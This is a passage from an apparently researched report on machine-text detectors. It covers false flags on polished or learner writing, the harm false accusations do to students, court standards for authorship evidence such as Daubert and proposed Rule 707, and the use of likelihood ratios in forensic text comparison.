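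More editing moved most detectors' scores further, but the amount of editing accounted for at most about 4% of the variation for any one detector. The study tested no commercial detectors. It also included no machine text, so it can't show whether editing would have changed the detection rate too. Because it had no originals by native speakers, it measures the effect of editing, not a bias against learners. Gahye Jeong, one of the three researchers, works at Wordvice, which supplied the data and sells the editing service under study, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. The uncertain thresholds are a bigger problem for the headline figures than that interest.

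This study and the one on autistic writers both used OpenAI's GPT-2 detector with a threshold of 0.5. The detector flagged fewer than 2% of Reddit posts and about 93% of the manuscripts. The posts are casual and the manuscripts formal, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

Kirichenko's Russian study points to formality as well. A classifier using 22 style features wrongly flagged 3.8% of 803 human texts from before 2022, the median across 18 test runs. The median was 6.6% for scientific articles, 3.4% for translations and 1.3% for news. The classifier flagged the news articles least even though editors had polished them, so editing alone doesn't make a text look machine-written. But each category came from one genre, so Kirichenko can't separate the effect of formal style from that of scientific subject matter.

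### When a model does the polishing

Many writers now ask a chatbot to do what Wordvice's editors do. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested how detectors respond:

1. They took 300 human texts from six genres, all of them older than the widespread use of language models.
2. Five models, among them GPT-4o and Llama-2-7B, polished each text in 11 ways. Four instructions ranged from "extremely minor" to "major" changes, and seven asked the model to modify between 1% and 75% of the words.
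3. The researchers discarded versions whose meaning had drifted from the original, which left about 14,700.
4. They ran 12 detectors on the results, with each threshold at the point of greatest accuracy on unpolished human and machine texts. Most detectors then wrongly flagged between 1% and 8% of the untouched human texts.

After GPT-4o made extremely minor changes, the detectors flagged between 10% and 75% of the texts. GLTR, an older perplexity-based detector, flagged 7% before the changes and 41% after, and it flagged 27% when GPT-4o was told to change only 1% of the words. In Saha and Feizi's printed example, a blog post about moving house and watching films, GPT-4o mostly added commas and capital letters and put asterisks around the film titles.

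Commercial detectors also flagged texts to which Llama-2-7B had made extremely minor changes. ZeroGPT flagged 32% of them, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. On average, the detectors flagged text polished by Llama-2, an old model, most often, at 45%, compared with 25% to 32% for the newer models. A student who uses a weaker, free model could therefore be more likely to be flagged than a classmate who makes the same request of a better one.

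The amount of polishing hardly affected some detectors. The larger of OpenAI's RoBERTa classifiers flagged 47.7% of the texts with minor changes and 52.0% of those with major ones. If a university permitted light correction but forbade rewriting, this classifier would be only 1.09 times as likely to flag a student who broke the rule as one who kept it. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of the texts after a request to change 1% of the words and 9.6% after a request to change 75%.

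In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, ChatGPT's help cut learners' false flags from 61% to 12%. The learners' essays had started out among the texts that detectors tend to flag, and ChatGPT moved them out by enriching their vocabulary. Saha and Feizi's texts had started out clearly classified as human. Polishing appears to move both kinds of text towards the same middle ground, where a detector may classify them either way.

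In Perrone and Romano's ARB benchmark, models rewrote whole human texts, an extreme form of polishing, and Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT missed most of these rewrites at a 1% false-positive rate. When a model rewrote its own earlier output, the two detectors still caught about 80%. Some features of the human original evidently survive a rewrite, perhaps its length or the order of its ideas. Together with the polishing results, this means that one detector may flag a text after a model has corrected its commas, while another may clear it after a model has replaced nearly every sentence.

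### Is it an error to flag polished text?

When a detector flags human writing that a machine has edited, researchers can reasonably count the flag as either a false accusation or a correct detection. The flag may correctly indicate that a machine chose the final words but wrongly suggest that it did the work, and the person reading the report usually cares about only one of these.

Ardito compares two invented students. Alice writes her own draft, asks a language model to refine it and accepts many of its suggestions. Bob has ChatGPT produce an essay minutes before the deadline, then changes a few words and rearranges some sentences. Alice's final text comes straight from a model, while Bob edited his by hand. A detector may therefore well rate Alice's essay as more likely to be machine-written, even though in most courses she has learned what the essay was meant to teach and Bob has learned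 nothing.

Dycke and colleagues, whose 2026 work Perrone and Romano summarise, define a minimum share of machine-written tokens, τ, above which a whole document counts as machine text. Most test collections have no stated value for τ and in effect count any involvement of a model as machine authorship. A 1,000-token essay in which a chatbot wrote 50 tokens is machine text with τ at 1% and human text with τ at 50%. Pangram's 43% on lightly polished texts is therefore a detection rate with τ at 1% and a false-positive rate with τ at 50%.

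*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) pairs human-written peer reviews that Pangram classified as human with LLM-polished versions that it classified as AI. In one pair, the original reviewer called a paper's analysis of image textures "interesting" and "quite thorough" and made a grammatical error. The polished version kept the reviewer's opinion but used the model's phrasing, opening with "a thorough and insightful analysis". These selected examples don't establish how often this happens, but they show what an editor would have to judge under a rule that allows polishing and bans generated reviews.

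Saha and Feizi recommend that detectors report degrees of AI involvement instead of a yes or no, and that developers include polished texts in training. Degrees would help if detectors could measure them, but the results on minor and major polishing suggest that several of the 12 cannot. A label such as "mixed" also leaves the hardest question unanswered, because Alice and Bob could both receive it.

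An institution should first state what it forbids. If it bans any use of a model, a flag on Alice's essay is correct, and the remaining question is whether a few corrected commas deserve a penalty. If it allows help with language, the same flag is a false positive, and the institution needs error rates for polished human texts, whereas vendors mostly publish rates for untouched ones. People who write in a second language have the most to gain from a chatbot's corrections, so a strict rule catches more of them even when the detector is unbiased.

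### What a false flag does to the person

Ardito collects cases from the first year of ChatGPT. In April 2023, one student cleared herself of an accusation only because Google Docs had automatically saved her drafts. Another had to pay for legal advice and a linguist's opinion before the university dropped the case. People have posted thousands of similar stories on social media, but nobody has checked them, and they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

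A student wrongly accused of using AI has less evidence to use in their defence than one wrongly accused of plagiarism. A plagiarism report links to the supposed source, so anyone can compare the two texts, but a detector gives only a score, which nothing in the essay itself can refute. Studies of misconduct investigations found that the formal process and the possible penalties cause severe anxiety, and Ardito expects false accusations to erode students' trust in their universities. Chambers and Kelley add that the strain may be worse for autistic students and others who react strongly to rejection, and that a damaged reputation can lose them jobs in a labour market that already excludes many autistic people.

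Small error rates also add up over a degree. Ardito calculates that an honest student who submits 70 pieces of work, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has a 50.5% chance of at least one. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that every student faces the same risk, but the evidence on vocabulary and formality suggests otherwise. Suppose instead that a detector wrongly flags a fifth of the work of the 5% of students whose ordinary style resembles a model's, and none of anyone else's. The average rate is still 1%, but each student in that group would face about 14 false flags over 70 pieces of work, and a teacher might easily take the repetition as proof of guilt.

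Fear of a false flag changes the behaviour of even unaccused people. Students have been advised to keep dated drafts, which is harmless, and to run their essays through commercial checkers before handing them in, which may be risky because the privacy terms of these services are often unclear. Ardito describes how such a service could pass an honest essay to a seller of ready-made coursework. If another student then bought it and submitted it first, the original writer would face a plagiarism report with a real matching source.

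## What courts require of evidence about who wrote a text

A university can largely decide for itself what counts as proof that a student used a chatbot, but in an American court, a judge first decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Over the past century, judges have shifted from asking whether specialists accept a method to asking whether anyone has tested it and how often it fails.

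### From general acceptance to tested reliability

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder wanted an expert to testify that he had passed an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to allow the testimony because specialists in the field did not yet generally accept the test. Most American courts adopted this general-acceptance rule, and New York and several other states still use it. For a machine-text detector, the outcome could depend on whom the judge counts as a specialist. The companies that build detectors accept them, but some education researchers oppose using them at all.

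The Supreme Court replaced the Frye rule in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a nausea drug had caused birth defects. It told judges to examine the reliability of scientific evidence themselves and suggested five considerations:

1. whether anyone can test the theory behind the evidence, and has done so
2. whether other scientists have reviewed it
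3. the method's known or potential error rate
4. whether standards control how experts apply it
5. whether the relevant experts generally accept it

The Court called this inquiry flexible and set no maximum error rate. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), it told appeals courts to overturn a trial judge's decision only for an abuse of discretion. Two judges can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same method, and both rulings can stand.

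In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), an engineer had relied mainly on looking at and feeling a tyre to judge why it failed. The US Supreme Court held that judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony, including testimony based on skill and experience. A linguist therefore can't avoid this check by saying that her work is not a science.

Since December 2023, the text of Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has stated that the party offering an expert must show that four things are more likely than not: the testimony will help the jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable methods, and the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel that drafts changes to the federal rules, explains that many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

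Judges apply the "more likely than not" standard to the reliability of the method, not to the correctness of its result. A judge may find that a detector is probably reliable on long English articles, but the jury may still conclude that the defendant wrote the article herself. The judge must exclude a detector that nobody has shown to be reliable on the kind of text in dispute, even if its result is correct.

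### What judges have let authorship experts say

At Patricia Hearst's 1976 trial for bank robbery, her lawyers wanted a psychologist, Margaret Singer, to testify that Hearst had not composed the political statements she recorded after a radical group kidnapped her. Singer had compared the style of the statements with Hearst's own. The judge excluded the testimony because the field was in its infancy and a contest between experts would distract the jury.

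In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal judge in New Jersey let a prosecution witness, FBI agent James Fitzgerald, point out similarities between anonymous letters and the defendant's known writing, and describe how often he had seen such habits in his work. The judge did not let him name the author, because this kind of analysis had no known error rate, no recognised standards and no system for accrediting experts.

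The Van Wyk compromise lets jurors check each similarity on the page but gives them no way to tell how many other people share those habits. An expert who selects the similarities can also suggest a conclusion without stating it. A short list of shared misspellings may impress a jury more than it should.

Experts also disagree. When Paul Ceglia sued Mark Zuckerberg for a large share of Facebook, he relied on emails that Zuckerberg had supposedly sent him. The linguist Gerald McMenamin concluded that Zuckerberg had not written them, and other forensic linguists disputed his conclusion. The court dismissed the suit in 2014 as a fraud after experts examined the paper contract and the files on Ceglia's computers.

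Immigration judges do not have to follow the Federal Rules of Evidence. In one asylum case, the computer scientist Patrick Juola compared the applicant's writing with anonymous articles critical of the applicant's home government, and the applicant eventually won asylum. Police also need far less evidence for a search warrant than a trial court requires. In the Unabomber case, a comparison of Ted Kaczynski's writings with the manifesto helped the FBI obtain a warrant, and the search produced physical evidence.

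The linguist Carole Chaski tried to meet the Daubert standard with computational methods. In a 2001 study, she tested traditional markers of authorship on texts by four writers. Sentence structure and the grammatical position of punctuation distinguished the writers, but spelling errors and vocabulary richness did not. In 2005 she reported about 95% accuracy for a method based on such features. In one of her cases, she concluded that a dead man's roommate had very likely written the suicide note on his computer. Her results made it possible to discuss an error rate, but rates measured on small groups of writers are weak evidence of the rate in the wider population.

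### English practice

English courts had no equivalent of Daubert when the forensic linguist Malcolm Coulthard described one of his cases in *On Admissible Linguistic Evidence* (2013). Lawyers had asked him who wrote an email about rumours of false accounts at a software company. Only three or four people knew enough to have sent it, and he had a database of about 190,000 emails and other texts. The case was still open when he described it.

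The lawyers wanted him to state how likely it was that a particular person wrote the email. Coulthard refused, because such a statement comes close to an opinion on guilt, and nobody can estimate that from the language alone. He uses two steps instead:

1. He asks whether the wording of the disputed text is compatible with a candidate's known writing, and stops if it isn't.
2. For the remaining candidates, he rates how distinctive the shared choices are on a five-point scale, from not distinctive to exceptionally distinctive.

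In 2012 he searched Google for phrases from the email to show how quickly wording becomes distinctive as a phrase gets longer. "Competitors" returned 185 million results, "unsuccessful competitors" returned 16,100, and "employees or unsuccessful competitors" returned none. The chief executive had used most of the email's distinctive vocabulary in other emails from the same weeks.

The search results are weaker evidence than they appear, because almost any sentence becomes unique if an analyst quotes enough of it. A count of zero therefore shows that the text is unusual but doesn't identify its author. The chief executive's emails concerned the same press story, so some overlap was inevitable. Coulthard had no separate collection of emails by the assistant who could send messages from the account, which made it harder to rule her out. The first trial ended with a hung jury.

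Coulthard discussed the case with American evidence experts, who thought most of his analysis would be admissible in the United States. He also considered a more modest role for the expert, which the lawyer and linguist Lawrence Solan calls a "tour guide". In this role, the expert points out features that jurors might miss, such as a connection between two distant paragraphs, and leaves the conclusion to them.

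England has since moved closer to Daubert. Under practice directions from 2014, criminal courts should consider the quality of an expert's data, the validity of the methods, and whether the opinion properly accounts for the methods' margin of uncertainty.

### Should a tested error rate decide admission?

Solan illustrates the choice with two imaginary experts. Lucy uses a computer program that has given the right answer in 88% of her tests. Lacy, a trained linguist, relies on 36 markers of style and long experience, but has never tested herself on texts whose authors are known. Ainsworth and Juola (2019) argue in *Who Wrote This? Modern Forensic Authorship Analysis as a Model for Valid Forensic Science* that courts should prefer Lucy. Lacy might be more accurate, but neither she nor the jury can know whether she is.

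A known error rate lets a jury calculate how strong the evidence is. Suppose four people could have written a threatening email, each equally likely, and Lucy's method is right 88% of the time whether or not the suspect wrote the text. If it attributes the email to the suspect, the probability that he wrote it rises from 25% to 71%. That might be enough in a civil suit, where the claim only has to be more likely than not, but not in a criminal trial. The jury can't do this calculation with Lacy's opinion, which comes with no known error rate.

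Ainsworth and Juola argue that a fundamental question in admitting any forensic evidence should be whether there is evidence that the method works on data like those in the case. The analyst should not know the right answers during testing, because expectations affect even experienced examiners. In one experiment they cite, five fingerprint experts unknowingly re-examined prints they had matched in earlier cases. When told that the prints came from a notorious false match, four of the five no longer called them a match. An expert who sees a detector's score before comparing two texts could be influenced in the same way.

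They offer their own field as a model, and its competitions do test methods the way they want. In a 2013 contest, 18 teams tried to decide whether the author of some computer-science textbook passages had also written another passage. Eight teams were at least 70% accurate, and two did worse than guessing. A combination of all the programs was right 86.7% of the time. A year later, 11 of 13 new programs beat the 2013 winner on essays.

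The 86.7% accuracy comes from 26 correct answers out of 30, so the true accuracy could be from about 69% to 96%. Ainsworth and Juola consider such rates far better than those of most forensic comparisons, but fingerprint examiners do better. The 2016 presidential science report they cite gives upper limits on the rate of false matches of 1 in 306 in one fingerprint study and 1 in 18 in another. Juola also practices the methods the article recommends.

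Juola's best-known case shows how independent tests could give a court an error rate. In 2013 a newspaper asked him whether J.K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. He compared it with a book by Rowling and one each by three other British crime writers, using word lengths, word pairs, four-character sequences and the 100 most common words. Only Rowling was among the two closest matches on every test, and she admitted writing the book.

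If the rankings were random, an author named in advance would pass four independent tests one time in 16. But the tests overlap, because many of the four-character sequences come from the most common words, so the result could occur by chance more often than that. If the real author was not on the list, one candidate might still resemble them on all four tests.

A strict rule requiring a known error rate would exclude some good evidence. In an Illinois kidnapping, the ransom note used "devil strip" for the grass between a pavement and the road. The linguist Roger Shuy knew that people say this around Akron, Ohio, and the police found that only one suspect came from there. Shuy could not have given an error rate for that inference, but anyone could check the regional usage in a dictionary of American dialects. Jurors have no independent way to check a machine-text detector's score.

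### Daubert's factors applied to machine-text evidence

A publisher suing a freelance writer for delivering machine-written articles could offer as evidence a detector result, a watermark test, or a stylometric comparison with the writer's earlier work. The evidence in the earlier sections is relevant to each factor a judge would consider.

| Factor | Commercial detector | Watermark test | Stylometric comparison |
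|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Good audits on reviews, news, fiction and abstracts; few on learners' writing | Large tests of published schemes; little outside testing of Claude's or ChatGPT's | Many shared test collections, which rarely resemble the case |
| Peer review | Independent audits, but vendors withhold training details | Published designs; providers may not disclose their settings | Decades of published work |
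| Error rate | 0% to 4% false positives in recent audits; varies with genre and length | Calculable false positives; many misses after paraphrasing | Depends on the writer, genre and length; often above 10% |
| Standards | Vendor chooses the threshold and can update the program | Provider holds the key and sets the threshold | Some protocols, but no agreed set of markers |
| General acceptance | Disputed | Sound statistics; disputed robustness | Strongest for common words in long texts |

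A publisher offering Pangram's results as evidence about long, unedited articles has a respectable case on testing and error rate. The case is weaker if the writer is learning English or asked a chatbot to correct her grammar, because the main audits included neither kind of text. Rule 702 also requires that the method be reliably applied to the facts, so the publisher would have to address those differences, and citing an average over novels and restaurant reviews might not be enough.

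The publisher should also say which output it relies on. Turnitin's false-positive rate for single sentences is about 4%, according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, well above the company's figure for whole documents. At that rate, a human-written article of 50 sentences would have two sentences highlighted by mistake on average. The highlighting is therefore poor evidence of which passages a machine wrote, even when the verdict on the whole document is reliable.

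A writer who offers a detector's "human" verdict in her defence needs its detection rate rather than its false-positive rate. If the detector catches 99% of unedited machine articles, the verdict is strong evidence against the claim that she submitted raw chatbot output. It is much weaker evidence if the publisher alleges that she used a humanizer. A judge who asks only for "the error rate" may therefore get one that doesn't apply to the allegation.

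A watermark's false-positive calculation would probably satisfy the error-rate factor better than anything else in the table. Relevance is the harder problem because a positive result does not show who ran the article through the model. The provider would also have to explain in court a test whose key it keeps secret.

Stylometry comes closest to answering the publisher's question if the expert has enough of the writer's earlier work from the same genre. But a mismatch in style would not show that a machine caused it, and the expert would have to show how often the method finds a mismatch between two texts by the same person.

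### What courts have done with detector scores so far

No American court appears to have published a decision that tests a detector's score under Frye, Daubert or Rule 702. Judges have seen detector results in disputes over school and university discipline. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a New York judge annulled a misconduct finding by Adelphi University. But the judge was reviewing the university's decision, not ruling on whether evidence is admissible at trial.

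When machine authorship has mattered in court, evidence other than detector results has established it. In the bankruptcy of Celsius Network, a cryptocurrency lender, an expert submitted a 172-page report that he had produced in 72 hours. Drug and Device Law Blog's *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (2026) recounts his testimony that artificial intelligence had written it on his instructions and that a comparable human report would have taken more than 1,000 hours. The court excluded the report because it found the contents unreliable.

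In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal case in Minnesota about the state's law against election deepfakes, one of the state's experts submitted a declaration citing articles that did not exist, and admitted that he had used a chatbot. In January 2025 the judge excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one, even though courts apply Rule 702 less strictly early in a case. An invented citation is better proof of careless chatbot use than a detector's score, because the other side can check whether the cited article exists.

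### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 governs expert testimony, and the Advisory Committee concluded that it does not clearly apply when a non-expert reports a program's output. For example, a publisher's office manager might testify that she pasted articles into a detector and it returned "100% AI". She offers no opinion of her own and may know nothing about the program. The hearsay rule, which generally bars witnesses from repeating what other people said outside court, probably does not apply either, because a program is not a person.

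The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (National Law Review, 2025) explains that the rule would have applied Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

The American College of Trial Lawyers supported proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 because machine-generated outputs often serve the same function as expert testimony (*Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already use AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

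Opponents raised several objections:

- It is too early. One witness at the January 2026 hearings, whose testimony U.S. Courts (2026) published, had found no case in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert.
- The term "machine-generated" is too broad, since it could include routine computer output.
- The rule might encourage what it is meant to prevent. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that it would probably bring more unreliable evidence into trials. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.
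- Rule 702's vocabulary suits human experts, so machines need standards of their own. But the same detector would then face different tests depending on whether an expert testified about it.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and prepared a new draft. The draft covers "artificial intelligence" rather than everything machine-generated, and requires a party to notify the other side in advance. The party would ordinarily have to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

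A detector that predicts whether a machine wrote a text fits the draft's definition of artificial intelligence, so the office manager's testimony would normally not be enough. A watermark test that only counts green tokens fits the definition less clearly, although the original wording would have included such a test.

The draft's explanatory note lists points for judges to consider, several of which match known weaknesses of detectors. One is whether the training data represent the population in the case, which matters when the writer is still learning English. Judges would also ask whether the system had been validated under similar conditions, whether its output could be reproduced later, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party had access to the system. A vendor that keeps its training data secret and replaces its model without notice would struggle to meet the last two.

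The note also addresses systems that nobody can explain, as is largely true of neural-network detectors. Judges should usually find such a system unreliable, but a party can overcome this if an expert describes the training and presents validation studies with a low error rate. A judge could therefore find a well-validated detector reliable even if nobody knows why it flagged a particular text.

The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to ask technical experts and lawyers whether the rule is necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid disputes over burdens on lawyers and the definition of AI. For now, a judge faced with a lay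 witness and a detector score must use the existing rules.

### When a party calls a document machine-made

The committee is also keeping a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for fabricated evidence, including text. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an email would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the email would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. Ordinarily, that party only has to present enough evidence for a jury to find the email authentic.

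A detector score might be an easy way to make the first showing, but the draft does not settle whether it would be enough. If it were, a false flag on a genuine email could make it harder for an honest party to use the email, particularly if that party writes formal or formulaic English. A vague claim that anyone could have used ChatGPT should not succeed. The draft's note cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), which upheld excluding a demonstration of how easily people can fake text messages because the defendant had not connected it to the messages in his case.

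The committee sees no need for this rule yet. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen respondents reported having dealt with deepfake issues.

### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks evidence law has a gap in how it treats AI statements, but that the expert rules are the wrong way to fill it. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin would widen the definition of hearsay to include statements by artificial intelligence, so that courts would treat a chatbot's statement under the same framework as another person's. This would exclude some AI evidence but not all of it.

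Bellin's proposed rule suits authorship disputes because people can now ask a general-purpose model who wrote a text. Under the rule, a witness who merely repeated the model's answer would face a hearsay objection. An expert could probably still rely on the answer if other experts in the field reasonably would, as Rule 703 already allows for hearsay. Rule 702 would then govern the expert's opinion.

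The Advisory Committee views hearsay differently. The usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, which is impossible with a program. Bellin's approach would therefore depend heavily on the exceptions to the hearsay rule, some of which could let in unreliable scores. For example, a publisher that ran every manuscript through a detector might argue that the results were routine business records. The judge would still have to decide whether the detector was trustworthy, which is the question Rule 707 was designed to address directly.

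Ontario may act sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes for civil cases. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the committee expected to have the text in November 2026.

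## How forensic scientists test and report an authorship comparison

Judges who apply the Daubert factors look for a known error rate, but a rate alone does not tell a jury how far one result should change its mind. Forensic scientists use the likelihood ratio for that:

likelihood ratio = probability of the finding if explanation A is true / probability of the finding if explanation B is true

Morrison and Thompson (2017), in *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony*, explain the likelihood ratio with hair colour. Suppose every witness to a crime agrees the offender was blond, and the police have arrested a blond suspect. If the suspect is the offender, the probability that the offender is blond is 100%. If someone else is the offender, the probability depends on where the crime happened. In Stockholm, where perhaps 80% of people are blond,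 the ratio of the two probabilities is 100/80, or 1.25, and the match is almost no evidence against the suspect. In Beijing, where perhaps 1% are blond, the ratio is 100, and the same match is much stronger evidence.

The top of the fraction measures similarity and the bottom measures typicality, which depends on the relevant population, meaning the other people who might have written the text. For a flagged essay, these are the students in that course, with a similar command of English, who could have written it honestly. A false-positive rate measured on novels and restaurant reviews may not apply to them.

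### From prior odds to a probability

Bayes' theorem shows what to do with the ratio. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely one explanation is compared with the other before anyone sees the finding. In the earlier class, where 10% of the essays are machine-written, the prior odds that an essay is machine-written are 1 to 9. Binoculars had a detection rate of 0.74 and a false positive rate of 0.01, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 74. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 74 to 9, or an 89% probability that a flagged essay is machine-written.

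If the FPR for writers like this student were 10%, the ratio would drop to 7.4, the odds to 7.4 to 9, and the probability that a machine wrote the essay to 45%. The same flagged essay would then be slightly more likely to be her own work than a machine's.

| Probability before the flag | After a flag with a ratio of 74 | After a flag with a ratio of 7.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 7% |
| 10% | 89% | 45% |
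| 50% | 99% | 88% |

A text that passes a detector also has a likelihood ratio. Binoculars passes 26% of machine texts and 99% of human ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a human wrote the text by about 3.8.

The expert has to state both explanations, because the ratio depends on which two are compared. If the student says she wrote the essay and then ran it through a paraphraser, the FPR for untouched human writing no longer applies. After rewriting by DIPPER, for example, a Binoculars flag has a ratio of only about 5.

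### Why the expert stops at the ratio

Ishihara, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison*, give two reasons why an expert should not report the posterior odds. The expert cannot calculate them without the prior odds, which depend on everything else the jury has heard. And whether the defendant wrote the text is often close to the question of guilt, which is for the jury to decide. An expert who includes the other evidence in a reported probability also risks having jurors count that evidence twice.

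Even when the ratio is reported, people can confuse the probability that an honest essay is flagged with the probability that a flagged essay is honest. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy. An example is "Only 1% of honest essays get flagged, so there is a 99% chance that she cheated." In a class where one essay in a hundred is machine-written, an essay flagged by Binoculars has a 43% chance of being machine-written.

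Official bodies have largely accepted the argument for the likelihood ratio. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes tells experts in every discipline to evaluate their findings with one, and the UK's forensic regulator said the main disciplines should use it by October 2026. Stylometry researchers have been slow to follow, and Cammarota and colleagues found that they rarely use the ratio or even discuss it.

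A detector's "98% AI-generated" might be a transformed model score, a percentile within some reference collection, the share of sentences that look machine-written, or a measure of similarity, according to Schnell. It is not a likelihood ratio or a posterior probability. Suppose, generously, that the vendor had adjusted its scores so that 98% of the texts scoring 98% in its test set were machine-written, and that half of the whole set was machine text. The odds that a text with that score was machine-written would be 49 to 1, and because the prior odds were even, the likelihood ratio would also be 49. In a class where 10% of essays are machine-written, an essay with the same score would have an 84% probability of being machine-written. Where 1% are, the probability would be 33%. A posterior probability of 100% would require an essay that no person could have written.

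### Turning a score into a ratio

Most authorship methods produce a score, such as Burrows's Delta, and calibration converts these scores into likelihood ratios that accurately reflect the strength of the evidence. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, compare calibration to weather forecasting, where a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. To calibrate an authorship method, the analyst runs it on many pairs of texts whose authors are known, some by the same author and some by different ones, and fits a curve from the scores to the ratios.

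A method can rank texts almost perfectly and still be badly calibrated. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that a detector trained on Kazakh texts had an AUROC of 0.998 but flagged 7.6% of human passages as machine-written at the default threshold of 0.5. Setting the threshold on local human writing fixes that kind of error. Perplexity-style detectors whose thresholds were set on Kazakh human texts wrongly flagged 0.6% to 1.4% of new ones, though they missed much of the machine text. Resetting the threshold does not fix a detector that has learned nothing relevant. One public detector flagged 81.4% of the human passages and had an AUROC of 0.292, so it tended to rate human text as more machine-like than machine text.

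Calibration needs texts like those in the case, which can be hard to find. Nobody has a large collection of threatening letters by known authors who share a suspect's dialect, for example. The analyst must also make choices that an opposing expert can challenge, such as whether to build the different-author pairs around the disputed text or around the suspect's writing. Barlow and colleagues tried to avoid calibration by correcting the scores of one method, LambdaG, for text length and repetitiveness. Across 15 collections, from academic papers to text messages, their better correction beat ordinary calibration in 45% of tests, and more than half of its losses were by less than 5%. It is therefore a reasonable fallback when case-like texts are scarce, though it still needs a collection of other people's writing for comparison.

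### Test texts that match the case

Following the rest of forensic science, Ishihara and colleagues require a validation test to reproduce the conditions of the case and use data relevant to it. They show what happens when an analyst ignores either requirement.

The researchers used Amazon reviews of about 700 to 800 words each and counted the 140 most frequent words and punctuation marks. Their imagined case compared a disputed review of a beauty product with a suspect's known review of a film. They built 1,776 same-author pairs and 1,776 different-author pairs with that mismatch, and the same number for each of three other conditions, which were groceries against phones, household goods against electronics, and topics picked at random. A statistical model scored each pair for similarity and typicality, and the researchers used a separate set of pairs to calibrate the scores.

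To grade the ratios they used the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

A perfect system scores 0, while one that always reports a ratio of 1, which gives the court no information, scores 1. The penalty for an error grows with the system's confidence. A ratio of 10 in favour of the wrong author adds a penalty of about 3.5, and a ratio of 100 adds about 6.7.

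When the analyst tested the system on the topic mismatch in the case, its cost, a measure of error where lower is better, was 0.78. The cost was 0.53 in tests on household goods against electronics and 0.64 on random topics. An expert who validated the system on either of those would have overstated its performance to the court.

In the second experiment, the test pairs always had the beauty and film mismatch, and only the background data changed. These are the mean costs, split into the part due to weak separation of authors and the part due to poor calibration:

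| Topics of the background data | Total cost | Weak separation | Poor calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty and film, as in the case | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| Groceries and phones | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Random topics | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Household goods and electronics | 1.29 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

The method separated authors equally well every time. With the wrong background data, its ratios became too extreme, including those that pointed to the wrong author. In the last row, a jury would have been better off without the ratios. Background texts on random topics were not a safe substitute for matching texts, although an analyst without matching texts might well use a large mixed collection.

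Even the matched system performed modestly. Its ratios reached no more than about 1,000 when they supported the correct conclusion, and some supported the wrong one by as much as 100. The study also covers only one statistical model and one kind of mismatch, while a real case may combine differences in genre, formality, audience and device. Ishihara and colleagues concede that nobody has established which of these differences matter enough to reproduce in testing. A newer method might handle a change of topic better, but that would need to be tested.

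For machine-text detectors, the corresponding conditions are topic, genre, length, language, the population of writers, and any editing the parties say took place. The measured false-positive rates for each group of writers differ enough between detectors and genres that an average over all writers cannot replace them.

### Error rates from known samples

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed the methods American crime laboratories use to match hair, bullets, fingerprints and other traces to a source. It had reason to be suspicious, because the FBI had found through DNA tests that 11% of the hairs its examiners matched under the microscope came from different people. A review of old trials had also found that FBI examiners gave scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the cases in which hair evidence helped incriminate a defendant.

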